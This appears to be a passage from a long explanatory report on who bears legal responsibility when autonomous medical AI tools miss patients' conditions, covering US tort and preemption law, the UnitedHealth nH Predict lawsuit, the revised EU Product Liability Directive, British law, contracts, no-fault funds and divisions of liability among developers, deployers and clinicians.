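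She would also have to identify the defect. For a design claim, many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design. She could propose a lower threshold, which would flag more people who go on to fall. But it would also raise more false alarms, and the clinic may have chosen the threshold. A fault such as a software update that misreads a common sensor is easier to prove. So is false advertising, such as a claim that the tool detects 95% of future falls.

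### Warnings when no doctor is involved

Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the prescribing clinician, who can then advise the patient. The rule assumes that the clinician will weigh the warning against the patient's circumstances.

Autonomous use weakens that assumption. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that a maker must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Courts developed a similar exception for mass vaccinations given without individual medical advice. A gait tool designed to run without a clinician appears to fit the exception, though few if any courts have applied it to such software.

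The developer could reply that the clinic's medical director was the intermediary, because the director read the manual and approved the protocol. This argument is reasonable for warnings meant for institutions, such as the need to test the tool locally. It is less convincing for a warning that a patient with a low score should still report a stumble, since the director never meets her. The patient would still have to show that a warning would have changed what she did, although some states presume that people follow adequate warnings.

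The rule gives developers a reason to want clinicians to sign each output. If the clinic's doctors had signed every low score without reading it, the patient would have been no better protected, but the developer could have argued in its defense that a clinician stood between the tool and the patient.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law can override, or preempt, state claims about medical devices. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones for a device. The effect depends on how the device reached the market:

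- **Premarket approval**, the most demanding route, blocks most state claims about the device's design and warnings. The Supreme Court decided this in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Patients can still sue over a violation of federal requirements if state law imposes the same duty.
- **The 510(k) route** usually leaves state claims intact, because the FDA compares the device with an older one instead of fully reviewing its safety. The leading case is *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).
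- **The De Novo route** is less settled. The maker of a program such as IDx-DR, the retinal software, could argue that its special controls are specific federal requirements that exclude additional state ones.

Federal preemption probably wouldn't block the hip patient's lawsuit. If the tool reached the market through 510(k) clearance, as a wellness product, or as exempt decision support, the FDA never gave it the kind of approval that blocks most state claims. But such light regulation also means she may have no public trial results or federal performance requirements to rely on.

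### Would a warning have saved her hip?

Even if the patient proves that the clinic was careless, she must usually also prove that proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented the fracture. The exercise programs described earlier reduced falls by 16% to 26%, so at best there is about a 25% chance that one would have prevented her fall. Under the usual rule she gets nothing, and neither does any other patient in her position, although proper care would have prevented many of their falls.

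Some states address this by compensating patients for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed damages in proportion to the chance that a doctor's negligence had taken away. If the fracture cost the patient $400,000 and she lost a 25% chance of avoiding it, she could claim about $100,000. Other states, including Texas, reject the doctrine, and some that accept it limit it to death or very serious injury. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, so the decision might help her in a claim against the clinic but not against the developer.

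She could get past 50% with evidence about her own case. If a sleeping pill was making her unsteady and a doctor who saw the nurse's note would have stopped it, an expert might say that stopping the pill would probably have been enough to prevent the fall.

A claim against the developer raises another problem, because a working version of the tool might also have missed her. The sensor in the earlier example misses 135 of every 300 people who fall. Suppose a faulty update raises this to 195, and that everyone the old version missed is still missed. The chance that the fault is to blame for a particular miss is:

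(195 − 135) / 195 ≈ 31%

In general, if a share m₀ of cases is missed without the fault and m₁ with it, the chance that the fault caused a given miss is (m₁ − m₀)/m₁. This exceeds 50% only if the fault more than doubles the number of misses. The gait tool would have to miss over 270 of 300 people before the update was more likely than not to have caused the average missed patient's result. A program that normally misses 2% of cancers would reach that point when it missed more than 4%. When statistics are the only evidence, it is therefore harder to link a fault to an individual injury if the tool was already inaccurate.

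Unlike human judgment, software can be rerun. An expert can run the patient's stored recording through the version from before the update and see whether it would have flagged her. This requires the original recording, both versions of the software and the threshold in use that day. If the clinic or developer deleted them, she may be left with the 31%. Even if the older version would have flagged her, she would still have to show that the exercise program would have worked.

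### The lawsuits so far

Few if any courts have assigned liability for a case that an autonomous clinical model missed. The most closely watched American lawsuits concern insurers that used software to help decide when to stop paying for care.

Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, describes the leading case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported then that the proposed class could include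 thousands of people in 21 states.

The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to Potter. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. Even if that is true, a reviewer who must stay within 1% of a prediction has little authority to disagree with it.

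The software's overall error rate could be far below the 90% that many people now quote. According to the complaint, patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no independent check of the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, a right to appeal protects few patients if hardly anyone uses it. Potter reports that across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

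In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law preempted them, but left those for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's coverage standards. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information, and the case was still pending in late September 2026. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over PxDx, the system that let doctors deny claims in batches.

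The Lokken case therefore depends largely on whether the insurer promised that a human would make the decision, and a ruling for the families wouldn't establish that relying on an unchecked prediction is always negligent. The hip patient could use the same argument only if her clinic had told her that a clinician would review her results.

Several states now require a human decision when an insurer refuses care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. Arizona's wording is better because it is harder to satisfy with a quick signature. Such state laws generally don't govern private Medicare plans like Lokken's, but federal rules require a suitable health professional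 to review those plans' medical denials. None of these laws would have helped the hip patient, since nobody denied her a treatment she or her doctor had requested.

### Europe's new product rules

European patients will soon find it easier to sue developers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. A patient has to show that a defect in the product caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless.

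Under the EU directive, software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Information does not, so a developer might argue that its model only provides information, the argument that succeeded in New Jersey. That argument should be weaker in Europe, because the directive's examples of information are e-books, media files and source code, and it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

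Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The patient could argue that a fall-risk tool exists to prevent falls. The developer would reply that the tool only estimates risk and that its miss rate had been disclosed. But a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. If the developer could foresee that clinics would leave low scores unread, an instruction to check each one may not protect the developer. This test is broader than the one in device law, which focuses on the maker's intended use.

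The clinic's mistakes wouldn't reduce what the developer owes her, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party also contributed to the harm. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic afterwards.

Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. She also benefits from several presumptions, which the developer may try to rebut:

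| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Likely value in her case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | High if it withholds its error rates |
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | High if it lacks legally required logs |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect | Low, because a wrong score looks like a right one |
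| The tool was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | High, because falls are the harm it should help prevent |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Mixed, because exercise prevents only a minority of falls |

The rule about logs will matter more after August 2028, when the AI Act's delayed requirements for medical devices start to apply. The presumption about typical harm could decide the case, since the developer would have to show that she would probably have fallen anyway. To do so, it could cite the same exercise trials that defeat her claim in many American states. The weight courts give to the trials' average results may depend on national law. French courts, for example, compensate lost chances, while German courts generally don't. In malpractice cases, however, German courts can presume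 causation after a gross error in treatment.

Developers remain liable for defects that their updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety while they control the software. They also can't avoid liability on the grounds that an AI system learned its harmful behavior after sale. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can also count as a manufacturer, so it could be liable without fault even if device law didn't require an outside body to assess the model.

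The patient normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. This helps people with low scores, who may not learn for years that they were scored. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear.

### Which European cases the new rules cover

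The directive will cover only products that first reach the market or come into use after December 8, 2026. If the clinic's tool was already on the market, the old rules still apply, which leave unclear whether software is a product. A substantial modification or update after that date may bring the tool under the directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A lawyer would therefore need to know when the developer released each version and what changed in it.

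Each country must also write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted where the 27 member states stood with less than four months to go:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law completed | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft legislation prepared | 12 |
| First steps taken, no published draft | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

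Germany's parliament has since passed its law implementing the directive, on October 8, and the government published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill as of December 4. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. However, national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay.

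The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares the drafts. Denmark's would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, such as a table of missed cases, while Finland's would limit orders to existing evidence. But Finland would not let makers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, a defense that most of the other countries are keeping. That defense would be weak for the gait tool anyway, because published studies already show how many falls such sensors miss.

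The directive does little to help the patient sue her clinic, unless the clinic built or substantially changed the tool. She would need to prove fault under national law, without the new presumptions. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one.

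The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act only sets duties and fines, and gives the patient no right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

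### Britain

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies in Great Britain. It follows the EU's old directive and doesn't clearly cover software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by the same deadline as EU countries, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

A British patient would therefore probably sue the NHS body or clinic for negligence. A doctor usually has a defense if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision and that opinion is logical. Proving causation could be even harder than in America. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy lost a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability because a hospital failed to diagnose his hip injury promptly. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance. On the figures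 used above, the woman with the broken hip would lose for the same reason.

### How contracts and insurance move the cost

Even after a court decides who owes the patient money, a contract between the clinic and the developer may determine who ultimately pays. Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees paid over some period. Suppose the clinic pays $30,000 a year, the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and the clinic settles with the patient for $400,000. Even if a software defect caused the harm, the clinic may recover only $30,000 from the developer. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can shift more of the cost to either the clinic or the developer.

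The contract may also say that a clinician must verify every output. A clinic that buys a tool to avoid this work and signs such a clause accepts a duty it doesn't intend to perform, and the developer can cite the clause if something goes wrong. A clinic that plans autonomous use should insist on a contract that describes that use, and on access to error rates, old software versions and logs.

These terms don't normally bind the patient, who never signed them. But a consumer who downloads a gait app may agree to terms that include a disclaimer, a liability cap or a requirement to use private arbitration instead of a court. American courts often enforce arbitration clauses, but whether they enforce waivers for personal injury varies by state. The EU directive doesn't allow a contract to limit the maker's liability to an injured person, though a larger manufacturer may agree not to seek repayment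 from a small software company whose component it uses.

Insurance can also leave gaps. A malpractice policy covers professional services, and an insurer may dispute whether that includes a score no professional read. The developer may need separate cover for products, technology errors and data loss. Reed Smith advises companies to check all three types of cover against the new directive. The definition of autonomous AI proposed by Digital Diagnostics' founder includes a promise by the developer to accept liability. Such a promise is worth little to a patient if the developer is insolvent and uninsured.

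### Athletes, workers and service members

Someone injured after a sports team, employer or army relied on a low-risk score may have fewer rights than a patient. In most American states, workers' compensation pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their wages without proof of fault. In exchange, the employee usually can't sue the employer for negligence. A warehouse worker whose employer assigned heavy lifting because of a low-risk score would therefore claim workers' compensation and could separately sue the developer.

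Professional athletes may also have to use the grievance process in their union's labor agreement, and their team can argue that they accepted the ordinary risks of the sport. College athletes usually can't claim workers' compensation, so they are more likely to sue for negligence, although some public universities are immune from such suits.

A false alarm causes a different harm, the loss of a job or contract. The EU directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a rejected player would have to rely on employment, equality or data protection law. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bans medical examinations before a job offer and restricts tests that screen out disabled people. An employer may call a gait test a fitness test, but that is harder to defend if the test estimates injury risk. The developer may also be sued. In 2024 a federal judge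 in California allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used its software.

American service members have the weakest legal position. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), they can't sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service. Since 2019 they have been able to file claims with the military for malpractice at its medical facilities, but a commander's use of a movement score during training probably doesn't qualify. They can sue the developer, but it may have a defense if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. That defense would be harder to use for a company that sells the armed forces the same tool it sells to sports teams, because the government probably didn't specify the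 design.

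## How should responsibility be shared?

Courts apply existing law, which can leave an injured patient without compensation. It is hard to say whether that is fair when nobody made a mistake in the ordinary sense. In the case of the woman with the broken hip, the nurse knew about her stumbles but had no part in the rating. The clinic's director had decided that low scores needed no follow-up but may never have heard of her. The developer knew roughly how many people its tool missed but did not know she was one of them.

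### Is there a responsibility gap?

People normally blame someone only if that person had some control over what happened and could have known what they were doing. Here the only person who could have known of the error did not make the decision, so no one meets both conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias named it in 2004, arguing that the makers of learning machines can't predict the machines' behavior well enough to be blamed for it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version, in which clinicians rely on an algorithm they can't verify and it becomes unclear whether they or the developers are responsible. The software can't be blamed, because it doesn't understand moral norms and can't have duties to a patient.

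Much of the gap in responsibility disappears if one asks who is responsible for the tool's error rate rather than for a single error. Nobody at the clinic could have known that the tool would miss this woman, but published studies had shown that such sensors miss almost half of the people who fall. The director accepted those misses in advance by approving the protocol, without knowing whom the tool would miss. The woman can fairly ask the director why people with low scores got no other help, and ask the developer whether it told the clinic about the misses.

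Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, separates three meanings of accountability: working out who is responsible for a harm, getting everyone to behave well, and compensating the injured. Working out responsibility takes three steps. The act has to be someone's own, that person has to justify it, and others then compare the justification with a standard for how the person ought to have acted. The protocol is clearly the director's own act, and the director can at least be expected to try to justify it. The comparison is difficult because medicine has few settled standards for scores that nobody reads. Mishra argues that the professions can write new standards for opaque models, and that patients can get compensation even if some responsibility gap remains.

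There is evidence that the standards could be set but haven't been. CTA, a trade association for technology companies, told the FDA that few established protocols settle who monitors generative AI tools after release. Better records can also reveal things that nobody could otherwise have known. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the stored records of 546 emergency admissions to test a system that logs the probability of every option it considers. In the four cases where the system was confident but wrong, they removed or replaced test results, ran it again, and traced each error to a single imaging report. But finding the cause doesn't settle who should answer for the error. Candidates include the radiologist who wrote the report, the developer whose model relied on it, and the hospital that connected the model to its reports.

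A careful developer and a careful hospital would still both miss some errors, such as a fault that affects only a group too small for any test to detect it, and the first patient harmed by such an error may have nobody to blame.

### Should the developer pay?

Abramoff and colleagues include the developer's liability in their definition of autonomous AI. The American Medical Association took a similar position in its 2019 policy, which requires developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept and insure against liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

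The best argument for holding the company responsible is that the buyer can't judge the output. A family doctor buys a retinal program because the practice has no eye specialist. The company has tested the program, knows more about where it fails, and can correct a fault in every clinic at once. It can also include the cost of rare injuries in the price, so that one patient doesn't bear it all.

Abramoff's company, Digital Diagnostics, publishes the article with this definition on its website, so it is fair to hold the company to the principle. But the definition is not a contract. It sets no amount and leaves open what happens if a clinic departs from the tested procedure, as the German hospital that tried IDx-DR did. A clinic that wants to rely on the promise needs it in the sales agreement, along with proof of insurance and a list of the uses it covers.

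The main objection to holding developers responsible is that they don't control what happens around the model. If the developer had to pay whenever the model correctly flagged a patient who then never saw a specialist and lost sight, the clinic would have less reason to improve its follow-up.

"The developer" may also be several companies, since many generative AI products run on a large model that another firm built. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of letting that firm send the agency confidential information about its model, while the company selling the medical device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This would give the FDA one company to hold to account. It would also put the seller in much the same position as a hospital, because it would have to vouch for something it can't fully inspect.

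### Should the deployer answer?

The deployer makes most of the choices that determine how a score affects patients. It may choose the threshold, and it decides which patients to test, what to offer those with low scores and whether anyone reads the results. It also holds the records that could show which patients the model missed. Even the Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2026) accepts that health care providers are responsible for the care they provide, though it adds that developers must also be accountable when their tools cause harm.

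The savings strengthen the case for giving the hospital some of the responsibility. The skin cancer software DERM saves an estimated £86 per case, so a hospital that used it on 1,000 patients would save about £86,000. If the hospital discharged 300 of them, one or two would probably have cancer. A dermatologist would have missed some of those cancers too. But if the hospital keeps the savings while someone else pays for the cancers a dermatologist would have caught, dropping the dermatologist's check will look cheaper than it is.

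Hospitals object that they lack the means to supervise these products. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA to set risk-based standards, aimed at vendors and developers, for evaluating devices after release. According to 24x7's account of the same comments, small, rural and safety-net hospitals may not have the staff to manage complex AI. Individual doctors have even less capacity. A federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AI principles of the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA opposed that part of the rule when the government proposed it. A doctor in a small practice can ask a vendor for test results by race and sex, but can hardly produce them alone.

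This is a good reason to help small hospitals, for instance through a regional service that pools their results, but a weaker reason to excuse them. A hospital isn't ready to use a model without case-by-case review if it can't find out what happens to its unflagged patients and has nobody to do so on its behalf.

### Following knowledge and control

The AMA generally holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. In an interview with TechNation, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld said that party will often not be the physician, and that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided". In its comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA asked for liability to be "appropriately apportioned" and for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

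The principle is the most attractive of the four positions because it assigns liability to those who can act to prevent harm. But it doesn't always justify limiting physicians' liability. A doctor who knows that a patient has stumbled twice, and has the time and authority to refer her, is well placed to prevent a fall. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their liability.

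Responsibility also can't depend only on what each party actually knew. A developer that never asks about missed cases knows less than one that follows them up, and it shouldn't owe less as a result. The test has to be what each party should have found out, which means assigning the duties beforehand. A workable division might be:

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The model was less accurate than the developer stated, or an update broke it | Developer |
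| The threshold, the patients or the follow-up didn't suit the model | Deployer |
| A reviewer with enough time, information and authority ignored a clear warning | That clinician, along with the employer |
| The developer knew of a weakness and the deployer never asked about it | Both |

The strongest objection to sharing responsibility among three parties is that each can blame the other two, and the patient may spend years finding out which of them is right. One solution is for the clinic that deployed the model to pay her first and recover the developer's share afterwards, since she knows which clinic tested her but may never have heard of the developer. This works only if the clinic has not signed a contract that caps the developer's share at a year's fees.

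### Paying patients without finding fault

A no-fault fund compensates people for a type of injury without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand has covered accidents this way since 1974. In 1986, after lawsuits had led several vaccine manufacturers to leave the market, the US Congress created a fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, because patients will find it very hard to prove who was at fault. A fund would also compensate patients for errors that nobody could have prevented. Hospitals might report missed cases more openly if reports didn't lead to lawsuits.

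A fund still has to decide which injuries to compensate. Of the 135 people in the gait example who fall without having been flagged, an exercise program would have prevented at most about 34 from falling, and nobody can tell which ones. Paying all 135 in full would compensate about 100 people who would have fallen anyway, while people who fell after a correct warning got nothing. The fund could instead pay each of the 135 a quarter of their loss, as some courts do for a lost chance.

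The main objection to a fund is that it weakens the incentive to prevent harm, since careful and careless contributors pay the same. Tying contributions to each tool's miss rate would help. Suppose that 1 in 100 missed falls breaks a hip, each fracture causes a loss of $400,000, and the fund covers a quarter of that loss. For every 1,000 people tested, the fund would pay $135,000 for 1.35 fractures, or $135 per person. If a tool missed half as many people, its maker would owe half as much, so makers would gain from improving their tools. Someone would first have to count the misses, which a fund doesn't do by itself.

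### The October 2026 comments

These positions came into conflict when the FDA asked for comments on its discussion paper about generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were pressing the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19, the last day for comments (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

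The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI companies and health systems, submitted its letter the same day. It wants the FDA to rate a tool's risk by how its output leads to clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer", rather than presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it themselves. The Chamber also wants the agency to weigh both the harm of sending people to care they don't need and the harm of failing to send people who need it.

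The two requests are partly compatible, because the provider groups were discussing who should ensure that a device is safe and the Chamber was discussing how to judge its risk. But they conflict over the reviewer. If having a qualified reviewer lowers a product's risk rating, its maker has a reason to require one in the instructions. The hospital must then supply that person, and responsibility moves back to the clinicians whom the provider groups wanted to protect. A company can show on paper that a reviewer will be present and qualified, but not that the reviewer will have enough time. The FDA could address this by lowering the rating only if reviewers catch the device's errors in a realistic test.

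The FDA can require developers to test and monitor their products, but state courts and legislatures mostly decide who compensates patients. The FDA's idea of comparing a device with an average clinician could complicate that decision, and Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how the comparison would fit with liability for harm. Suppose the software and the average clinician each miss 10 of every 100 cancers, and their errors are unrelated. The software would meet the FDA's standard, but nine out of ten patients whose cancers it missed could truthfully say that a clinician would have found their disease.

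### The clinician who only signs

A clinician who signs outputs without the means to judge them can be blamed for errors that result from other people's decisions. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want to prevent this through "meaningful human control", which would give clinicians the authority and information to overrule the software and would ban forced automation. This is a good standard for software that assists a doctor, the main subject of their article. Applied to a program like ChestLink, it would end autonomous use and, if the hospital added no staff, lead clinicians to sign more outputs without properly checking them. The article cites an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's agreement with their first impression in 5% to 30% of decisions.

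It would be fairer to limit each clinician's responsibility to what they could have changed, and to give the rest to whoever designed the work. The AMA's 2019 policy applies a version of this rule by assigning liability to whoever requires the use of an AI system in a way that stops others from reducing the risk. Under this rule, a hospital that tells one doctor to sign 200 reports in a shift would be responsible for the ones the doctor had no time to read. The doctor would still have a duty to say that the signatures don't show the reports were read.

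### Patients who have no clinician

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. This could drive useful tools away from people who have no alternative. Suppose a district has no radiologist, 50 of every 1,000 people tested have tuberculosis, and the software finds 45 of them. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm from the five missed cases and would get no credit for the 45 it found. If the developer leaves, all 50 people may go undiagnosed, and no one will owe them compensation.

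The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify excusing the developer altogether. A patient with a false negative can be worse off than one who had no test, because the result may persuade them to ignore a cough. The developer should at least pay if the software is less accurate than the developer claimed, and the health program should be held responsible if it sends people home without telling them when to come back.

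Many of these patients may not know that software made the decision. Brown and Yamoah argue that this breaks any form of accountability that relies on patients, since people can't question a reading they have never heard of. Besides the programs in Tanzania and Ghana, they describe software in Zambia that moved from a study of its accuracy into clinical use for diabetic retinopathy. Patients there, they write, had no formal way to learn that a machine had assessed them or to ask for a clinician's opinion. They propose three minimum conditions:

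- Health workers tell patients, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer analyzed their data.
- A patient or clinician can have a person review the result before anyone acts on it.
- Patients get an explanation that they can understand.

Brown and Yamoah report that no African country had formal AI regulation as of 2024, so they see purchasing rules as the quickest way to impose these conditions. A health ministry could refuse to buy any system whose results nobody can stop. They drew on published studies and program documents, not patient interviews, and they call the three conditions hypotheses that still need testing.

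The first condition is easy to defend because a health worker can meet it with one sentence. The second is harder because patients can't use a right to a radiologist's opinion where there is no radiologist. A program could offer a remote reading or, for tuberculosis, a laboratory test of the patient's sputum. Telling patients about the software also shouldn't shift responsibility onto them. Someone who agrees to a computer's reading because the alternative is no reading hasn't agreed to bear the consequences of its mistakes.

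### A missed injury in a team and in the army

The rugby player in the earlier example has a sore knee and a falsely reassuring score. Suppose her club plays her because of the score and she tears a ligament. In the army, a recruit with the same score reports pain in his shin, and his commander sends him on a march that breaks the bone. The four positions give different answers:

| Position | Rugby club | Army |
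|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | The company, if it sold the score as a guide to injury | The same, but one faulty score could affect thousands of recruits |
| The deployer answers | The club, which chose to play her | The army, which ordered both the test and the march |
| Responsibility follows knowledge and control | Mostly the club, and the company if it hid poor test results | Almost entirely the army, because a recruit can't refuse |
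| A no-fault fund pays | The fund, even if the club did nothing wrong | The fund, even if the commander did nothing wrong |

In the study of Marine officer candidates, only 6 of the 160 injured people were in the highest-risk group on the force-plate measure. If the developer had to pay for every missed injury, it would owe money for the other 154 and could not afford to sell such predictions. With accuracy that low, it probably shouldn't sell them. But the payments would make little sense as compensation, because a wrong score harms an athlete or recruit when someone relies on it, and the school never acted on the scores. In both examples, the decisive mistake was to trust a weak score over a person's report of pain, so the club and the army should be held responsible first.

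If the company sold its product only as a measure of fitness, it bears little or no responsibility, because the club used the product for something the company never claimed it could do. If the company privately told the club that the score predicted knee injuries, both should be held responsible. The player might share responsibility if she had hidden her pain to keep her place. It would be harsher to say that of a recruit, because a recruit may be punished for refusing to march.

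Some forms of no-fault payment already exist for some athletes, through workers' compensation, and for American service members, through medical and disability benefits. These payments don't require anyone to check whether the score works, so a club or an army could keep using it after every injury. They also don't compensate a player or recruit who is kept out because of a false alarm, since that person has no injury to claim for.
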